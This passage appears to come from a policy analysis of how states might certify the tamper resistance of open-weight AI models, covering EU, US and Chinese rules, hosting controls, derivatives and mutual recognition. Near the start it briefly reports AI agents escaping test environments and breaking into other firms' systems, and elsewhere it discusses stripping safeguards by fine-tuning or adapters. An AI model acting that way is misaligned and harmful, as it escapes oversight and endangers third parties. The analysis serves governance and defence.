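Virkkunen said in October that several Chinese companies were among those that had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She did not name them, and it is unclear from the report whether the questions concerned safety, copyright or both. In November, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that information requests are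 always the first step and that investigations could follow. The Commission does not appear to have fined a Chinese developer under the Act or recalled a Chinese model.

The tests at the Joint Research Centre are also not an enforcement measure. A Commission spokesperson described them as part of a scientific comparison that includes American and European models. They may matter later, because the EU has asked the centre and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to create a joint platform for testing AI. ENISA is experimenting with several Chinese open-weight models too. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it. The EU could use these environments to produce the evidence for a certificate if it chose to create one.

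### One model under three sets of rules

Some jurisdictions outside the EU also use numerical thresholds. The table compares a hypothetical open-weight model from a Chinese developer with the EU's rules, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the draft Chinese export licence. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3, and was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for the largest Chinese training runs.

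| Rule | Threshold | Does the model meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by a factor of two | Presumed systemic risk, so no open-source exemption |
| California's SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 operations | No, it has a fifth of the amount | Outside the law's definition of a frontier model |
| China's draft, compute test | At least 10^26 FLOP | No | No licence needed on this ground |
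| China's draft, size test | At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Export licence, granted automatically if the weights are public |

The European result does not depend on a precise estimate. The Commission accepts compute figures that are accurate to within 30%, and a model reported at 2 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold even if the true figure were 30% lower.

In the EU, the developer would therefore have to notify the European Commission, appoint a representative and evaluate the model for systemic risk. In California, it would have none of the duties SB 53 imposes for frontier models. In China, it would need a licence only if the draft became law. But the files would be the same in all three places, and removing their safeguards would take the same effort.

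The choice of threshold also affects how easily a market state can check a foreign developer's claims. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but they have to estimate the training compute or trust the developer, because it cannot be determined from the files. The Commission can act if a company fails to notify it, but it first needs grounds for thinking that the model is over the threshold.

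### The United States and other market states

The American federal government has chosen not to test foreign open-weight models before people in the United States use them. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). At a closed meeting on 4 August, the White House told American companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models (The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*). The administration finalised the programme's framework in August but had not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

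Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticises this exclusion, which he understands to cover American open models too. He wants every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet American safety requirements as a condition of access to the American market. He thinks this would also give China a reason to cooperate on AI risks, because its developers would have something to gain.

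MacCarthy rejects the argument that safety rules for open models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can sometimes do the same to closed models, and that the possibility of removal is no excuse for leaving safeguards out. This is a fair argument for requiring basic protections but a weaker reason to trust them, because the operator of a closed model can cut off a user who attacks it, while nobody can do so once the user has downloaded the weights.

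Few other countries impose binding duties on the companies that train models. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only six were binding law. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment, and thirty allowed for assessment by an independent third party. They conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, although their detailed findings list an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation rule that applies to developers. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya had drafted mandatory evaluation duties but not enacted them by the end of July 2026.

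Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can enforce its conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot require changes. Japan sets testing requirements for generative AI that the government buys, which gives it influence over suppliers that want public contracts but none over a developer that just posts weights online.

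### A developer beyond the market state's reach

The hardest case for this approach is a developer with no staff, assets or sales in the market state. Suppose a small Chinese laboratory uploads a model with systemic risk, appoints no European representative and ignores the AI Office's letters. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its turnover were €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the limit would be €15 million. But the fine would do little to make the laboratory comply if the Commission could not collect it.

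The requirement to appoint a representative is meant to give the AI Office a contact inside the EU. It helps with companies that intend to comply, but a developer that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this duty too. A representative who resigns in protest gives the AI Office a useful warning but leaves it without a local contact.

A dispute over DeepSeek's app suggests that a state's power over a developer with no presence there may depend on companies the state can reach more easily. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad or to withdraw its app voluntarily. DeepSeek did neither, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată din magazinele Apple*, and in June Kamp turned to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. The dispute concerned user data sent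 to China, and would not have arisen for someone who ran DeepSeek's weights on a private computer.

A refusal to certify would still affect law-abiding users. A bank in Frankfurt would avoid a model it could not lawfully use, and a developer hoping to sell services to the bank would have a reason to improve its safeguards. The refusal would do less against the attackers tamper resistance is meant to stop, since someone outside the EU could still strip the model's safeguards and use it against a German hospital.

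A country or bloc with a large market might protect itself by getting developers to raise their standards worldwide. Schwab and colleagues review two opposing views. One is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe, so EU rules need not change what other countries receive. The other is that complying with the Code of Practice means changing the model itself, and because separate versions are expensive, signatories will use the European standard globally. A separate European version would be especially ineffective for open weights, because Europeans could download the version with weaker safeguards released for everyone else. The EU would gain real protection only if the developer released the stronger version alone.

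The EU's bargaining position is too weak for it to assume that foreign developers would seek its certificate. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* warns that Chinese restrictions could deprive Europe of cheap alternatives to American services. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company has decided to replace models from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, with Chinese open-weight ones. If the EU refused to certify such models, its own companies would suffer much of the harm, while a developer that earned nothing in Europe might lose very little.

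The state where a model is used has the most influence over developers that want to do business there. If a developer does not want to, the state can still test the published files and tell its residents what it found. But to stop people from using an unsafe model, it has to act against the hubs, cloud hosts and users in its jurisdiction.

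## The view that hosts and users should be controlled instead of releases

A state that cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model can still regulate the companies that bring the files to its residents. Germany has no power over an upload in Hangzhou, but it can tell a data centre in Frankfurt which models it may run and a public hospital which ones it may buy. Supporters of this approach would leave releases alone and attach the certificate to what happens afterwards. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

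1. A state cannot prevent a release by a developer outside its power.
2. Most lawful use of open-weight models passes through model hubs, cloud hosts and business customers.
3. The state has legal power over many of those companies, wherever the model came from.
4. It should therefore require a certificate for hosting, buying or using a model, and not for publishing it.

Khawam (2026) takes a similar view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks American export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

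The premise about lawful use is the hardest to check. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. A lot of use therefore passes through one intermediary. But a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records, and Uren cites congressional investigators' warning that such data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. A state has power over these companies too, but it must first find out what they are running.

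Legal reach also varies by country. Japan can regulate Japanese hosts and buyers, but it has less direct power over an American hub such as Hugging Face.

### What hubs and cloud hosts can do

A model hub such as Hugging Face can refuse an upload, remove a model or require a certificate before listing a model. These powers matter because so many people look for models in the same place. Chinese models alone accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

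Hubs could probably do the most good by refusing to host derivatives whose makers have removed the safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to remove them. If hubs stopped listing these models, casual users would have to remove the safeguards themselves or find a copy on a hub in another country.

Cloud hosts have more control because they run the model every time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys ways to govern models while they are running, and 15 of its 20 mechanisms rely on technology that commercial providers already have in production. Fine-tuning defeats the controls inside a model, but controls that the host applies from outside can survive. For example, a host can screen prompts and replies with a separate filter, whatever its customer has done to the weights.

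The law can also require a commercial host to include the filter. Tamper resistance would then matter less for hosted models, and a certifier could test the whole service, including its filters, instead of the weights alone.

Controls on hosts and users have limits even within a regulated cloud. Ansari's favourable ratings rest on his assumption that the host cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. He found no mechanism adequate against a host with the resources of a state. Checking customers' identities is manageable when a few large firms rent thousands of chips for months, but harder when software sends huge numbers of small requests. Inspecting each request also intrudes on users' privacy. A company that rents out bare servers may not know which model its customer has installed.

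### What the United States adopted and what it considered

Between July and November 2026, American officials and legislators discussed most of the other ways to control use but adopted few of them. The table lists the main measures and their last reported status.

| Measure | Status | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | In force | Civilian agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers |
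| China FIREWALL Act | Bill introduced on 1 October | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed | The Department of Defense |
| Sanctions on developers accused of copying American models | Considered | Companies dealing with those developers |
| Security guarantees and liability for hosts | Considered, then stalled | American companies hosting Chinese models |
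| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November | Companies such as Airbnb |

The measure in force is a procurement ban that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued on 24 July and published in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their networks unless they obtain an exception, and the department will review the order every year. National security systems fall under other authorities. Several agencies and states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

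A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator because it can refuse a product without forbidding anyone else to use it, but this also limits what a procurement ban can achieve. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that the order leaves private computers and personal use untouched. The order also names only DeepSeek. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

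The order excludes DeepSeek regardless of test results, so it is not a form of certification. DHS mainly cited the risk that data entered into DeepSeek's services would reach China, along with flaws in its iPhone app. It also suggested that the models themselves might contain malware. None of these reasons concerns safeguards that fail after fine-tuning. But the government could use the same purchasing power to require a certificate from every supplier, American or Chinese.

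Congress has considered going further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from a longer list of Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent. Neither measure had become law when Zhou wrote in mid-October.

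Sanctions are a poor way of controlling files that are already public. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not export specified goods and technology without a licence. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is on the list, but anyone can still download its weights, according to a joint report of 20 November by two House committees, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). This gives reason to doubt the claim in ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. A listing can still deprive a developer of chips and frighten its business customers.

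The proposal closest to a certificate was an executive order that would have required American hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone compromised them. ChinaTechNews reports that the order and draft supply-chain rules stalled after officials objected that more regulation would hurt innovation. A host facing liability would want evidence before it offered a model, and its insurer might ask for an independent test. But no certifier can honestly guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold, so a host might drop Chinese models.

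In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed a milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. Hindustan Times, carrying the Reuters report, described it as a way to "name and shame" without imposing restrictions, and said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, who objected that political pressure would override companies' commercial judgement.

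Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company told Reuters that it runs mostly American models, and that its few Chinese ones are open-source and run only through approved providers based in the United States. This arrangement addresses much of the concern about sending data to China, and the United States could regulate the providers. But the weights are the same wherever they run, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

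Under a disclosure duty, companies such as Airbnb would have to tell customers where a model came from, which is weak evidence about its safeguards. The government could instead make companies disclose which certificate a model holds, if any. This would be more useful to customers and would apply equally to models from every country.

Political pressure may change companies' behaviour even without a new law. Cursor, an American coding tool owned by SpaceX, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX also develops its own models, which gave it another reason to switch. The committees' report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's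 *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

### Why a certificate has to follow derivatives

Rules on hosting and procurement would be easy to avoid if they covered only the original model. If Japan had refused to certify DeepSeek V3 for public projects, an official checking a list of refused models would not have found Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on V3 but was released under a different name by a Japanese company. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a model by the Japanese laboratory Abeja, also funded by the government, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion are similarly built on Qwen.

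The configuration files that revealed the origin of Rakuten's model describe its structure so that software can load it. A publisher who wanted to hide a model's origin could edit these files, so a certification law would need to make companies declare which model they started from and penalise false declarations.

American drafters have already tried to cover derivatives. The DHS order extends to other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Section 1651 would cover models substantially derived from restricted ones by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation (training one model on another's output). A distilled model may contain none of the original's weights, so its origin can be very hard to prove. Covering derivatives this broadly makes sense in a ban based on origin,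 but a certifier would have less need to do so, because a distilled model is a new model and requires its own test.

The opposite mistake would be to assume that a derivative inherits the original's certificate. Suppose a certifier has found that no attack costing up to *B* pushes the harm score of model θ above the threshold τ. A company then makes a change *m*, at cost *c*, to produce the derivative m(θ). Anyone who attacks the derivative is in effect completing an attack on the original that the company began. If the certificate covers the combined procedure and the costs simply add up, it supports only this weaker claim about the derivative:

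For every attack *a* that costs no more than *B* − *c*: h(a(m(θ))) ≤ τ

With a budget *B* of $10,000, if a company spent $4,000 on fine-tuning, its model would be certified to resist only attacks costing up to $6,000. If the company spent $15,000, the original certificate would give no assurance. Rakuten almost certainly spent far more than that on its model. Compression would use little of the budget, but the certifier would need to have considered attacks that combine it with fine-tuning.

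Requiring a new test for every derivative is impractical. According to Just Security, Qwen alone has more than 200,000 derivatives. At $10,000 per test, testing them all would cost more than $2 billion. A workable rule might require a new test only when someone offers a derivative commercially or when many people download it. The EU's compute threshold for downstream providers would be too high to serve as the trigger.

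### What a file hash proves

A host that wants to run a certified model has to check that it has the right files. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

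If a certifier published the hashes of the files it tested, a host could compare them with the hashes of its own copies. Some companies already do similar checks. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators that it validates model files with hashes, according to Uren.

A matching hash proves that the host has the same files as the certifier, provided the published hash is genuine. It does not show whether the files are safe, who trained the model, or which model it came from. Customers who use a model through an API never receive the files, so they must trust the host's statement about what it is running or rely on an auditor.

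A hash match fails as soon as anyone fine-tunes, merges or compresses the weights. It can also fail when someone saves unchanged weights in another format or splits them among a different number of files. Hashes therefore work well for a list of approved files, because any altered file drops off the list automatically, but badly for a list of banned files, because a trivial edit is enough to escape it.

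A model whose weights match the certified ones can still behave differently. Many people fine-tune by creating an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that software applies when it loads the model. An adapter can remove a model's refusals without changing the original files or their hashes. A certificate would therefore need to list every component that affects the model's behaviour, and a hosting rule would need to forbid hosts from loading anything else under that certificate.

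### Whether a refusal only moves users elsewhere

Sceptics doubt that refusing a model reduces risk, even if hosts obey, because they think users will choose another model, perhaps in a place where regulators can see less. Just Security makes this argument about proposals to stop American developers from publishing weights. It expects such a ban to lead more of the world to use Chinese models without slowing China down.

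In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also points to the smuggling of export-controlled chips.

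Some users of a refused open-weight model would probably switch. Stanford HAI, a university institute, says users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better. People with those priorities can easily move to something similar if it is available. But Gomes's evidence does not measure how many would switch, or to what. The Gartner figure concerns public tools that employers had banned, and it includes organisations that only suspected their use.

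A certifier also wants people to switch if they move to a safer model. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 businesses use an uncertified model and each creates one unit of expected harm. A business that moves to a certified model creates half a unit, while one that runs an unmonitored copy creates three. If 900 businesses move to certified models and 100 run unmonitored copies, total harm falls from 1,000 to 750. If 300 run unmonitored copies and the rest move to certified models, it rises to 1,250. With these figures, the refusal increases total harm once more than a fifth of the businesses run unmonitored copies.

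It therefore matters a great deal whether certified substitutes are available, and Gomes accepts that subsidised access to supervised cloud services would keep more users where they can be monitored. Price is an obstacle, as American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to Uren. A government that refuses the cheapest models may have to help pay for an alternative.

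An earlier Just Security article, *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, offers a better test of when a refusal is worthwhile. It proposes judging each model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. A release may add little risk if comparable open models exist, but it could add a lot if the model offers a new dangerous ability, such as help with designing biological weapons.

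Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were already public and performed comparably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). On this measure, refusing a certificate to gpt-oss-120b alone would have achieved little, because an attacker could have used either of the other two models.

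Judging each model only against the last one can be dangerous because small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of ten releases made a type of attack 5% more likely than the release before, no single release would look decisive, but together they would make the attack about 63% more likely. A certifier could avoid this by setting a fixed limit on total capability. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones.

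### What a lag of months is worth

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones often come up in this debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the best closed models lead open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited a January estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI's figure compares countries rather than open and closed models.

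The gap in a dangerous skill can also be much smaller than the average gap. The House committees reject the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The developer that reported the finding competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified the Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far.

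Refusing a model delays access to its abilities only until users can get something comparable, which may take less than the seven months by which open models trail the closed frontier. Suppose two open models both trail by seven months, but one comes out in March and the other in May. Blocking the first would delay access to its abilities by two months at most. Blocking both would extend the delay until a third appeared. Refusal would cause the full seven-month delay only if a developer at the frontier were about to publish its best model and no other open model would match it within that time.

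These calculations also assume that the refusal prevents access. When a state acts only through hosts and buyers, people outside its reach can download the model on the day of release, so the refusal does not delay their access.

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. A software company that learns from a closed model's tests which flaws AI can exploit may be able to repair them before an open model can exploit them too. A delay of a few months would help much less if the defence were a new vaccine. Refusing a certificate also harms lawful users less when the gap between models is small, because they lose little by switching to a certified one.

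### Users who avoid regulated hosts

Controls on lawful businesses, like a market state's refusal to certify, do little to stop attackers, who can run the weights where no host will check for a certificate. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

Attackers are already using models whose weights are public. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which hackers used a DeepSeek model in 14 countries. They targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and telecoms companies, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). That article does not specify where the model ran. If the hackers rented it from a regulated host, the host might have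 detected them or cut them off, but no hosting rule would have affected them if they ran it on their own machines.

Hosts have some control even over attackers who use large models, because many groups would have to rent the equipment to run them. An attacker would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load even the 1.4-terabyte version of Kimi K3. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer, however, and they keep getting more capable.

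An attacker who has to rent computing power can also rent it abroad. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips used for AI. If only one of those 30 countries required a certificate, the attacker could still try the other 29.

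## The view that certifiers should recognise each other's results

Mutual recognition could let one test of a model's weights serve many countries. Without it, if thirty countries each required their own certificate, a developer might have to pay for thirty tests of the same files. At $1 million a test, the low end of the budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, that would cost $30 million. A company that gives its weights away has little reason to pay that much.

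Mutual recognition could also give other states some influence over a model while its release can still be stopped. The home state's certifier, which has early access to the model, would test it using a method that the other states trust and have agreed to. No such agreement appears to exist for tamper resistance.

### What one state can accept from another

Suppose the French company Mistral plans to publish an open-weight model, and a French laboratory tests the model's safeguards by attacking them. Japan could agree to accept the laboratory's data, a French certificate issued under Japanese rules, or a French certificate issued under French rules.

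If Japan accepted only the test data, it would still reach its own verdict. The laboratory might report harm scores of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 after three attacks. France could pass the model with a threshold of 0.20 while Japan failed it with one of 0.10. Japan would keep its own standard and avoid paying to run the attacks itself. But Japanese officials could trust the data only if the laboratory shared its methods in detail, and some of those methods would be dangerous if malicious people obtained them.

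If Japan accepted French certificates, a French certifier would apply Japan's test, and Japan would treat the certificate as its own. Mistral, a French developer, could then qualify for both markets in France before releasing a model. Japan would still write its own rules but would depend on the French certifier to apply them competently. A certifier that served ten countries might have to apply ten tests.

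If Japan accepted France's rules as equivalent, any model that satisfied them would be lawful in Japan, even though the French test differed from the Japanese one. This would save developers the most work, but Japan would be relying on future French decisions as well as present ones. If France later halved its attack budget, models with weaker safeguards could enter Japan until the Japanese government ended the agreement. (A related proposal would have an international body certify whole states instead of individual models.)

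### What trade agreements provide

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds China, the EU, Japan and the United States, encourages all three kinds of acceptance. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of each other's tests and certification procedures "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that those procedures give the same assurance as their own. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, and Article 2.7 asks them to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent. These articles would not oblige Japan to accept a French certificate that it had good reason to doubt.

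The agreement also forbids members to make testing harder for foreign suppliers than for domestic suppliers of similar products. A state that required certificates only for Chinese models might therefore face a complaint, although it could argue that national security justified the difference. But it is unclear whether the agreement applies to downloaded weights, because it covers goods and WTO members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service. A server sold with a model installed would be easier to classify.

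The mutual recognition agreement that the United States and the European Community signed in May 1998 shows how accepting another country's certificates can work. It covered six sectors, including telecoms equipment, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. In telecoms, a European body could assess equipment against American requirements, and an American body could do the reverse. The agreement did not generally make the two sides' regulations equivalent, and each side kept the right to choose its own level of protection.

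Recognition worked for telecoms equipment but achieved little for electrical safety. In medicines, each side was supposed to rely on the other's factory inspections once it had judged the inspectors equivalent to its own. The two sides did not finish those assessments under the original terms, which they rewrote in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration finished recognising the inspectors of every EU member state in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed. Governments would have to compare their tests of tamper resistance much faster, because attackers would find new methods well before 21 years had passed.

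### Whether the AI Act allows foreign certifiers

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows for accepting foreign certificates, but not for general-purpose models. It concerns notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU governments designate to assess certain products. Bodies from a non-EU country can do the same work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard.

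Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models are in another chapter, which gives notified bodies no role.

If a Japanese company built a high-risk system on Qwen and the Act required an outside body to assess it, a Japanese body authorised under Article 39 could do so and might examine the model as one component. Its certificate would apply to that system, not to the weights that everyone else downloads. Qwen's developer could still send the AI Office a foreign laboratory's report as evidence, but the Commission would not have to accept the findings. The EU would probably need new legislation to give foreign certificates of tamper resistance a formal status.

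### The Common Criteria arrangement

The closest working precedent is in computer security. The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. An independent laboratory examines the product, and a certifier reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept certificates from one another's certifiers. Common Criteria (2000), an early text of the arrangement covering 13 countries, says the aim is to let people buy or use a certified product without further evaluation.

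Countries in the arrangement can accept certificates without issuing them. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, France, Japan and India, and another 18 that only accept them, including Israel, Ukraine and Bangladesh. Poland only accepted certificates when it joined in 2018, but began issuing them in 2023. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the UK stopped issuing them in 2019 because its cybersecurity centre thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand for it. The UK still accepts certificates from other members.

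This division of roles would suit AI, since few governments have the staff and computing power to test a leading model's safeguards by attacking them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include researchers from Alibaba Cloud and the University of Cambridge, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for open-source AI, data governance and supply-chain security, which the report grouped under one indicator. The report calls on countries to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Such evidence would make recognition easier, but it would not commit any state to accepting another's results.

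Under the 2000 text of the CCRA, a new country or certifier can join only if every existing member agrees. A candidate certifier must also go through a "shadow certification", in which outside experts follow its work on a real product. Members then reassess each certifier at least every five years. Any member may decline to recognise a certificate if a disagreement about it cannot be resolved, or if the product will protect classified information. The arrangement is not legally binding, and a certificate is not a warranty. Governments that rely on a foreign certificate normally see a public summary of the evaluation, while the laboratory's full report goes to the certifier.

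### Why recognition stops at a low level

Common Criteria evaluations have seven assurance levels, and higher levels require more thorough examination. In 2000 the members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4, but the general limit is now level 2. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that members treat a certificate at level 3 or above as level 2 unless the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, which is a shared specification of the security that a type of product needs.

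The members' management committee agreed to move towards shared profiles in Paris in September 2012, according to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*. According to the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement*, it did so because it wanted "comparable, reproducible" results at reasonable cost, and more secure ordinary products that weren't much more expensive or much slower to reach the market. It concluded that members should recognise only the level they could all achieve under each profile. This makes sense because evaluators who examine a product in depth without a shared specification have to rely on their own judgement.

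atsec (2012), a company that carries out such evaluations, objected that a product might need several evaluations under different national schemes even if the governments buying it had identical requirements. atsec had a commercial interest in demand for higher-level evaluations, but its objection identifies a real cost of the limit. Members preserve trust by not recognising the most demanding evaluations automatically, although those are the ones that cost the most to repeat.

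The same limit would be a serious problem for tamper resistance. At level 2, a product only has to resist attackers with "basic" attack potential, a rating based on their time, skill, equipment, access and knowledge of the product. A certificate of tamper resistance is most useful if it covers well-funded, skilled attackers. If states recognised only tests with small attack budgets, each would still have to run the expensive tests itself.

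States could avoid this by writing a shared profile for tamper resistance that specifies the attacks, a budget, a harm measure and a threshold. But they would have to work faster than the Common Criteria communities usually do. The group for printers and copiers took from September 2021 to October 2022 to get from its first public draft to a finished profile. Certificates also normally stay on the official product list for five years, while a new attack could make a certificate of tamper resistance obsolete within months. Certifiers would therefore need to add attacks to the profile often and retest models still in use.

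A small group of states may be able to recognise a wider range of certificates than a large one. An EU certification scheme, created by Commission regulation in 2024, covers higher assurance levels than the worldwide arrangement, and CSEC's *EP-302* describes how Sweden's certifier runs the two alongside each other. Governments could similarly recognise basic AI tests widely and demanding ones only among close partners.

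China is not a member of the CCRA, although it has a national standard based on the Common Criteria. Products developed in China can still obtain recognised certificates, because only the certifier, not the developer, has to belong to a member country. Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* describes how the company's Shanghai laboratory, which an American body accredited, helps clients prepare for evaluation, while the official certification takes place in Spain. An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way if the developer let a foreign certifier examine its model before release.

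### When one certificate can replace another

Two certificates may both claim that a model is tamper-resistant and still mean different things. Suppose France and Japan certify models as follows, with invented figures:

| | French certificate | Japanese certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless examples, merging with another model | Fine-tuning on harmful examples |
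| Attack budget | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm measure | Share of 200 dangerous requests answered usefully | Same |
| Highest permitted score | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Japan can safely accept the French certificate, because it covers every attack the Japanese one does, and a model that meets France's limit of 0.10 also meets Japan's limit of 0.20. But France can't accept the Japanese certificate, because it doesn't cover merging or attacks that cost more than $10,000. Recognition should therefore run only one way, even if diplomats would prefer a symmetrical agreement.

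The general rule uses the notation for a certificate from the first section. Let *S* be the set of attacks that a certificate covers and that cost no more than its budget *B*. The French certificate (F) can replace the Japanese one (J) for the same model files if three conditions hold:

- S(J) ⊆ S(F), meaning that the French certificate covers every attack in the Japanese one.
- h(J) ≤ h(F) for every altered model, meaning that the French measure never gives a lower harm score than the Japanese one.
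- τ(F) ≤ τ(J), meaning that the French threshold is at least as strict.

If all three hold, then for every attack *a* that Japan covers, the Japanese harm score of the attacked model a(θ) is no higher than the French score. The French score is no higher than France's threshold, which is no higher than Japan's, so the model passes the Japanese test too.

A larger testing budget alone does not let one country's certificate replace another's. Suppose Japan adds a $100 attack that compresses the model and then fine-tunes it briefly. If French testers never tried that combination, France's $50,000 budget does not help, and neither certificate can now replace the other. Japan could still accept the French results for the attacks both tests include and run only the missing one.

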